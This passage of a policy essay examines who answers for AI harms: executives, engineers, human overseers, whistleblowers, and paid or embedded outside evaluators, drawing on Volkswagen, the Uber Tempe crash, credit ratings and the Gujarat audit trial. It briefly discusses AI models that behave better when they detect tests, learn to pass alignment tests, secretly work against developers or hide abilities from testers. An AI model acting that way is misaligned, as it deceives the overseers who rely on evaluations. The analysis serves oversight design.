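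Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had inflated its earnings by billions of dollars, was the first chief executive to stand trial under these provisions. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. But prosecutors still had to prove what Scrushy knew, even with his signature, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a judge in a civil case, which requires less proof, ordered him to pay about 2.9 billion dollars over the same fraud.

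Some evidence suggests that the Act changed companies' behaviour. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after 2002 companies inflated their profits less through accounting estimates but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act changed many things at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of certification. But it suggests that if an executive at an AI company had to certify a single danger score, staff might improve that score and neglect dangers it does not measure.

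### What AI rules ask of executives

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in 2025, comes closest to a senior managers regime. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to allocate responsibility for systemic risk at every level. A board committee might oversee the risks, while executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing them. A chief risk officer might support and monitor that work, and an internal or outside auditor checks that it is adequate. The company must give these people enough money, staff and computing power. The safety framework it gives to the AI Office describes how it has allocated responsibility.

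This resembles the British statement of responsibilities without the personal penalty. If a head of research ignored a risk that the framework had assigned to her, the Commission could fine the company, but nothing in the code lets it fine her. The Commission would have evidence that the task was hers, and the company's board could use the same evidence to dismiss her.

American rules require less. California requires a large developer's framework to describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows it, but the state fines the company. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and points of contact. A point of contact receives the regulator's letters and need not have managed the work that went wrong.

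In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders can sue directors personally if they in bad faith fail to set up any system for monitoring serious risks, or ignore warnings from the system they have. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. By the same reasoning, directors of an AI company could be vulnerable to such a suit if they never discussed the safety of its models. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to the people its product had hurt.

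### When engineers face discipline, lawsuits or prison

An employer can discipline or dismiss an engineer for careless work, within the limits of the contract and employment law. An injured person can in principle also sue the engineer for negligence, because employees remain liable for their own wrongs. In practice, claimants sue the company, which has more money and is liable for what its staff do in the course of their jobs. California also requires employers to cover losses employees incur by doing their work. This includes losses from obeying an unlawful instruction, unless the employee believed at the time that it was unlawful. An engineer in California who makes an honest mistake is therefore unlikely to pay for it personally.

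Prosecutors usually have to prove that an engineer took part in a deception or, where someone has died, was grossly careless, and not just that the engineer made a mistake. James Liang, an engineer at Volkswagen, took part in a deception. In 2006 he and his colleagues realised that a new diesel engine could not both satisfy customers and meet American limits on nitrogen oxides. They designed software that recognised when a car was in an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Liang later moved to the United States and attended meetings at which colleagues assured regulators that the cars complied.

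James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiracy over software that cheated emissions tests. His lawyers argued he was not the mastermind, but the judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, ten times the amount prosecutors had requested. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators about the software, received seven years in prison. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, in 2018, but he was in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

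Liang's case shows that working under superiors is no defence for an engineer who knowingly helps to deceive a regulator. It applies less easily to engineers who are only careless. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave better in tests even if nobody programmed it to. An engineer whose model learns to do this has not done what Liang did, but her conduct would be much closer to Liang's if she discovered the behaviour and then helped to present the test results to a regulator as reliable. Even then a conviction would be uncertain, because prosecutors must persuade a jury of what one employee knew and intended. In 2022 jurors acquitted a Boeing pilot accused of deceiving regulators about the 737 MAX.

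Licensing AI engineers would create a penalty more severe than dismissal but less severe than prison. In the United States, a civil engineer who approves the plans for a public bridge generally needs a state licence and can lose it for negligence. Supporters can argue that licensing would give AI engineers a duty to the public separate from their duty to their employer. An engineer who refused to approve an unsafe release could say that signing would end her career, and the company could not replace her with a more compliant person who had no licence.

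The experience of software engineering counts against licensing AI engineers. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing software engineers because it thought the step premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American licensing boards introduced a national examination for them in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. AI engineering changes faster than most software work, so examiners would struggle to decide what a competent engineer must know. In banking, where British firms must certify every year that certain staff below senior manager level are fit for their jobs, several respondents told HM Treasury that the certificate had become a formality.

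Requiring a qualified person to approve each major release would be more practical than licensing everyone who trains models. That person would need access to the test results and the power to refuse approval. Otherwise, a company could have a junior engineer sign and blame her later.

### The operator as a moral crumple zone

People who work alongside automated systems already risk being blamed for failures over which they had limited control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for such cases. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technological system and the company behind it.

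One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that the system had signaled a valve to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, but it had stuck open. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the display had misled them. In such a system, the operator appears to be in charge, but the designers have decided what she can see and when she can act.

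The crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case for the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Vasquez had been looking at her mobile phone for much of the trip.

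Uber had made Vasquez's job harder. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so Vasquez heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

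Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier. Its cameras could show whether drivers were paying attention, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. Arizona had invited companies to test self-driving cars with few conditions, and the NTSB criticised the state's oversight as insufficient. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed the failings of Uber and the state as contributing factors.

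A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The company had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and Arizona's governor had suspended its right to test there. No state official faced charges. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

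The punishments fit Elish's pattern, since the only person convicted was the one in the car. The facts fit it less well, because Vasquez was partly to blame. The police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, and paying attention was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, as Uber had reason to know, and the company had removed the colleague who might have noticed her phone. Her fault does not explain why she was the only one punished. In Thompson's terms, the prosecutor charged the person who most directly caused the death and charged nobody for failing to take precautions that would have made it less likely.

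The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight will create many jobs of this kind. The overseer of a high-risk system should be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. She should also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. These requirements address the problem at Three Mile Island, where operators could not see the plant's true state.

They address the Tempe problem less well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies can also make faulty systems seem acceptable. An employer might ask one employee to check 400 rankings of job applicants in a seven-hour day. She would have about a minute for each, so she would probably approve nearly all of them. If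 a rejected applicant later proved discrimination, the employer could point to her approval.

The Act would fine the employer or the provider, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining the overseer. The employer's duty to give overseers the necessary competence, authority and support could become her best defence. She might use the system's logs to show how many cases she had to check each day, and her emails to show whether anyone acted when she objected. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uber had removed this kind of second check, but the second person can become as inattentive as the first.

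### Protection for staff who raise concerns

Five days before the Tempe crash, an Uber manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the company's test cars were routinely in accidents and that some safety drivers lacked proper training. Warnings like this can prevent harm. They also affect who is responsible afterwards, because an executive who has read one can no longer claim not to have known about the problem. Employees are less likely to send them if they expect to lose their jobs for doing so.

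Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with the authority to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she was dismissed and shows that her report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

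Illinois will protect the same kind of staff from January 2027 and let them use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Morrison Foerster notes that the Illinois act creates no private right of action, so an employee would have to rely on the attorney general or sue under the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and report concerns every quarter to officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. California's SB 53 already requires such a channel with the same monthly and quarterly reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. New York's law on frontier models has no whistleblower provisions.

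Connecticut protects staff without regulating frontier models more widely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, the law has since October 2026 banned retaliation against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to open an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. But it does not require them to publish a safety framework, so an employee there has no published promise to compare the company's conduct with.

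All three laws focus on catastrophes. An engineer who knew that the invented bank's agent sent money to the wrong accounts would probably have no protection under any of them, because the likely losses were far below 1 billion dollars. She would have to rely on general employment law. None of the three states has copied the British banking rule that makes a named senior manager responsible for how well the firm's whistleblowing arrangements work.

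OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, raised the question of whether staff can speak freely to outside reviewers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

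OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

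The researchers gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their letter, they say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also deny leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

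The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have spoken to METR as part of his job and still disclosed something that company policy prohibited. OpenAI may also have chosen to strictly enforce a vague policy because the conversations had become inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the policy and the messages. Whatever the reason, the researchers say the dismissals have made remaining staff afraid to speak up, and reviewers depend on staff to explain what the documents leave out.

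Whistleblower law would probably not have helped Korbak. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, writing before the researchers published their letter. Bullock said California protects employees who report to the government or within the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one, though he reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

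There is good reason for caution. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the disputed information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could help an attacker. But an evaluator the company has invited in is different from a journalist or an organisation the employee chose. Where a law requires an outside audit, legislators could add the appointed auditor to the list of people to whom staff may safely report. They would still have to decide how much an employee may tell the auditor without asking a manager first.

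## How reviewers are chosen, paid and given access

Rules on what employees may tell an auditor limit an outside review. The company under review may also choose the auditor, pay it, decide which systems it sees and remove passages from its report.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical bank's agent let the reviewer test only transfers within one country, and the wrongful transfers all went abroad. The reviewer could not have found the fault, so on Matthias's principle that people answer only for what they can control, it should not take the blame for missing it. But if its certificate called the agent safe for "transfers" in general, it should answer for that claim. A reviewer offered narrow terms can still turn down the job or, if its contract allows, describe the limits of what it saw.

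### When the reviewed company pays

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until about 1970 the large American agencies sold their ratings to investors, who wanted accurate ones. The agencies then began to charge the companies and banks that issued the bonds. An issuer wants a high grade so it can pay less interest, and it can go to another agency if it doesn't get one. The banks that packaged home loans into securities before 2008 had particularly strong bargaining power, since a few of them brought the agencies much of their most profitable work. These banks could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous.

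According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of the mortgage securities with that grade were later downgraded. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices, so these figures do not prove that the fees caused the errors.

Better evidence comes from the years between 1970, when Moody's began to charge issuers, and 1974, when Standard & Poor's did the same. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did in those years. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were expected to bring large fees or had weak credit, where an agency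 had the most reason to be generous.

The EU AI Act allows a similar conflict of interest, because a provider that needs a notified body can generally choose which one to hire and pays its fee. The Act makes it harder to shop around, since the provider must declare that it has not applied to another body at the same time, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority assesses it instead.

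Frontier developers have made their own arrangements for evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large firms, so an Accenture evaluator who reported a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that her colleagues sell.

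METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It still depends on those companies, because a developer that disliked a harsh report could decline to invite METR back, and METR would lose the internal material that makes its work valuable.

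Little so far suggests that this has made METR timid. When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, METR (2026) replied that the company's report did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared later. But METR is one organisation with a reputation to protect, and a less well-known evaluator might behave differently if one developer provided most of its work.

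### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had a new one:

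- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent technical staff revisited some plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

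The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The state had not tightened its limits or raised its penalties. The most likely explanation is that managers expected an honest report to get them in trouble with the regulator.

These results are strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and checks them. But the trial made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the new pay. An AI law that copied only the central fund might have a much smaller effect.

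The comparison with AI is weakest where it depends on measurement. A technician who revisits a chimney can compare her reading with the auditor's and with a legal limit. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. A second reviewer who repeated a flawed test would get the same reassuring answer. Repeat checks would therefore be better at catching a reviewer who invented or softened a result than one who honestly used a bad method.

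Random assignment also needs enough competent reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had many firms able to sample smoke and waste water, but few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and some of those already work with the developers. If three evaluators all hope for future access to the same five companies, choosing among them at random would leave much of the conflict of interest in place. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, whereas the White House commitment has no penalties, so a randomly assigned, well-paid and honest AI auditor would have less effect under it.

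### What a reviewer can vouch for at each level of access

A reviewer with no conflicts of interest may still have too little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AI evaluators, universities and policy groups, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that could detect a company trying to deceive its auditor.

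- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system. It can vouch for how that system performed in its tests, but not for the rest of the company or for the completeness of what the company supplied.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and a view of the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. The auditor can test more of the company's statements and vouch for some of its practices. It still cannot exclude a serious deception.
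- **AAL-3** would require the auditor to take fewer of the company's claims on trust across its systems and procedures. It is not yet feasible, and it would fall short of the assurance at the top level.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception large enough to change its conclusions. This is not yet feasible either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In the bank case, an AAL-1 reviewer could vouch that the agent it received sent the test payments to the right accounts, but would have to trust the developer that the bank was getting the same version. An AAL-2 reviewer might compare the two versions, read the release records and ask engineers about earlier failures, but could still miss a forgery if the developer had faked the records.

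The levels describe how much an auditor can know, so a high level does not mean a system is safe. An AAL-2 audit might find dangerous failures that an AAL-1 audit would have missed. The developer could then advertise the level and leave out the findings, so a certificate would need to state both.

A review's reliability depends on its age as well as its depth. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days, because developers change the model, the software around it and the way people use it. They want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions end. If the bank's developer updated the agent a week after the review, the reviewer should not have to answer for a fault the update introduced, provided the certificate named the version it covered.

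Review of a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing anything. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it would be one of the organisations given access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

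### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. The agreements that followed differ in what the evaluators can see and publish.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants outsiders to see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also thinks an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees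 work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems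 in training.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose assessors have described their terms in most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Four questions about subversion, over four months | OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks |
| Control of the report | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports | Transluce has editorial control |
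| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

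OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before the company fixes it, but it could also postpone bad news until after a product launch. METR's summary of its redaction terms with Anthropic does not mention a power to delay publication.

Transluce has much less access than an OpenAI employee. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, can screen them for security and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. This could keep the most important finding out of the public report. If Transluce discovered that an internal model deceived its testers and that the released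 models did not, the report could cover only the released models.

The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee would see the complete version, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. In Bovens's terms, the committee could act as a forum because it can question OpenAI's managers about what Transluce found, but it is part of the same organisation as the company under review. A regulator or a court would have to learn of the problem in another way.

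OpenAI's terms also limit how assessors can use conversations with employees. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company against an employee's mistaken remark. It also weakens the testimony of an employee who knows that a safety check never took place, since there may be no document to prove it.

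Two features of these agreements are clearly useful. Apollo has the right to explain the conditions of its work, so readers can tell whether it found no problem or was unable to look for one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Transluce also takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. A future court or regulator could use the published list of refused requests to decide whether Transluce or OpenAI should answer for a gap.

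Mowshowitz thinks the pilots do not fulfil Altman's promise, but he welcomes them because OpenAI began them voluntarily and the assessors are credible. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman offered. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. That criticism is fair on accountability, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for the staff whose work it examines. Those findings could still make the models safer.

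### What readers lose when evidence stays private

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are acceptably safe, and METR reviews some of them. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, compared that claim with the internal version of the report. They worked for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

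Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

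A reader with only the public report would therefore have reached roughly the right conclusion for partly the wrong reason. This matters because capability is the factor most likely to change. If the risk is low because the models are weak, next year's models need better safeguards, while a reader who credits the monitoring might think the present safeguards are enough. Jurkovic and colleagues could correct this impression in general terms, but readers could not inspect the examples and judge how serious they were. The reviewers themselves could review only what Anthropic had put in the internal report, so they could not vouch for anything it had left out.

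In another part of the same report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in the private version, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but didn't show how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

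METR had deeper access for its own study of the speed-up, but the redactions were heavier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could list, in general terms, the important evidence that it was and was not allowed to discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second expert opinion would be most useful.

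Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. On the same day Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee. Byrne has the better argument on that point. If Anthropic still fears a leak, it could offer a supervised reading room, but so far it has offered Parliament only the redacted report.

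Companies that give reviewers access do not always redact heavily. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The difference in redaction may be due to the subject, since a competitor can learn more from how a company accelerates its research than from how its agents misbehave.

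### Who should choose and pay

Lawmakers could let a public body assign reviewers, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. Some evidence from Gujarat supports this approach. The obstacle may be political. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the immediate requirement with a study, and regulators never created the board. An assigning body could also choose badly if it did not understand the work, or favour reviewers who never embarrassed the government.

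Under pooled fees, every developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on AI, and the fund would pay the reviewers. If developers could still choose their reviewers, lenient reviewers would get more work than strict ones, so pooling needs to be combined with assigning reviewers to developers. Even without assignment, pooling would let a small nonprofit afford a long investigation without asking the developer for money.

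A rotation rule would require a developer to change its reviewer after a fixed number of years. A reviewer that will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it, and knows that a successor may find what it overlooked. But each change would also lose the knowledge the old reviewer had built up. Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firms, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. At a company that replaces its main model every few months, a reviewer could spend much of its term learning how the systems work. Because there are few qualified reviewers, the same firms would also keep replacing each other.

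A government could instead employ the reviewers. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance to work out when it should. They argue that a public body should do more of the work when:

- the risks are uncertain, or could seriously harm people outside the company;
- it is expensive or intrusive to verify what the company says;
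- the audit requires sensitive information.

These conditions make independence more important than speed. Industry structure also matters. Private firms can more easily provide the flexible supply of auditors that a large market with many companies needs, while a government can more realistically staff reviews of a few large companies. Strong public concern also helps a public body get the money to build expertise.

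Applying this to advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a company's governance and security and test its models without internal access. The public body might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. The recommendation is reasonable, but the nine cases provide limited support for it. The study describes who audits in each industry and assumes that arrangements suited to an industry's conditions work better, but it does not measure whether public auditors prevent more accidents.

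The main arguments for private reviewers are skill and speed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough technical expertise or adapt quickly enough. They prefer a mix of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, with public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Competing reviewers may also invent better tests, and one may notice a danger that another misses, whereas a single government office with a mistaken method could wrongly approve models from every developer. Insurers might review systems too, since they would lose money on a bad approval.

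Competition among reviewers helps only if they compete to be accurate. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The borrowers were the customers who could switch agencies, so the agencies had reason to compete by giving higher ratings.

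A public body could use the same rivalry differently by assigning private reviewers, repeating some of their tests and giving more work to those whose results it could reproduce. This would suit the bank's agent quite well, because a reviewer can test payments from the outside, without secret information about how the developer trained the model, and it is easy to check whether money reached the right account. It would be much harder with a frontier model that might hide its abilities from testers. The public body would then need its own experts inside the company to know which reviewers deserved more work.

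## Whether passing a review reduces a developer's liability

Suppose a competent reviewer passes the bank's agent, which then sends 10 million dollars to the wrong accounts, and the customers sue the developer for negligence. The developer will reply that an outside expert found nothing wrong. The law can give that reply one of four effects, from weakest to strongest:

- No effect. The court ignores the review, and the developer has to defend itself with other evidence.
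- Evidence of care. The developer can show the review to the jury, which decides how much it is worth. The customers might answer that the reviewer tested only transfers within one country.
- A presumption of care. The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the customers rebut this. The strength of the presumption depends on what they have to prove.
- Full protection. The court dismisses the claim, even if the customers could prove that the developer was careless.

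Without a special rule, American courts generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the company liable, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a jury could find an AI developer careless even if the developer had done everything a reviewer asked.

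### Approved devices and approved drugs

Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protects the makers of some medical devices from most lawsuits but gives drug companies much less protection. In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure stated on its label. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued over the catheter's design and label, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements for devices to the FDA's, and the Court held that a negligence claim under state law would impose such a requirement.

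The protection in *Riegel* depends on a demanding review. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, on which the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. Most devices take a lighter route, in which the FDA mainly checks whether they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court had refused in 1996 to give devices cleared that way the same protection. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by the lighter route and approved only 32 by the full one. Even after full approval, patients can sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's own requirements.

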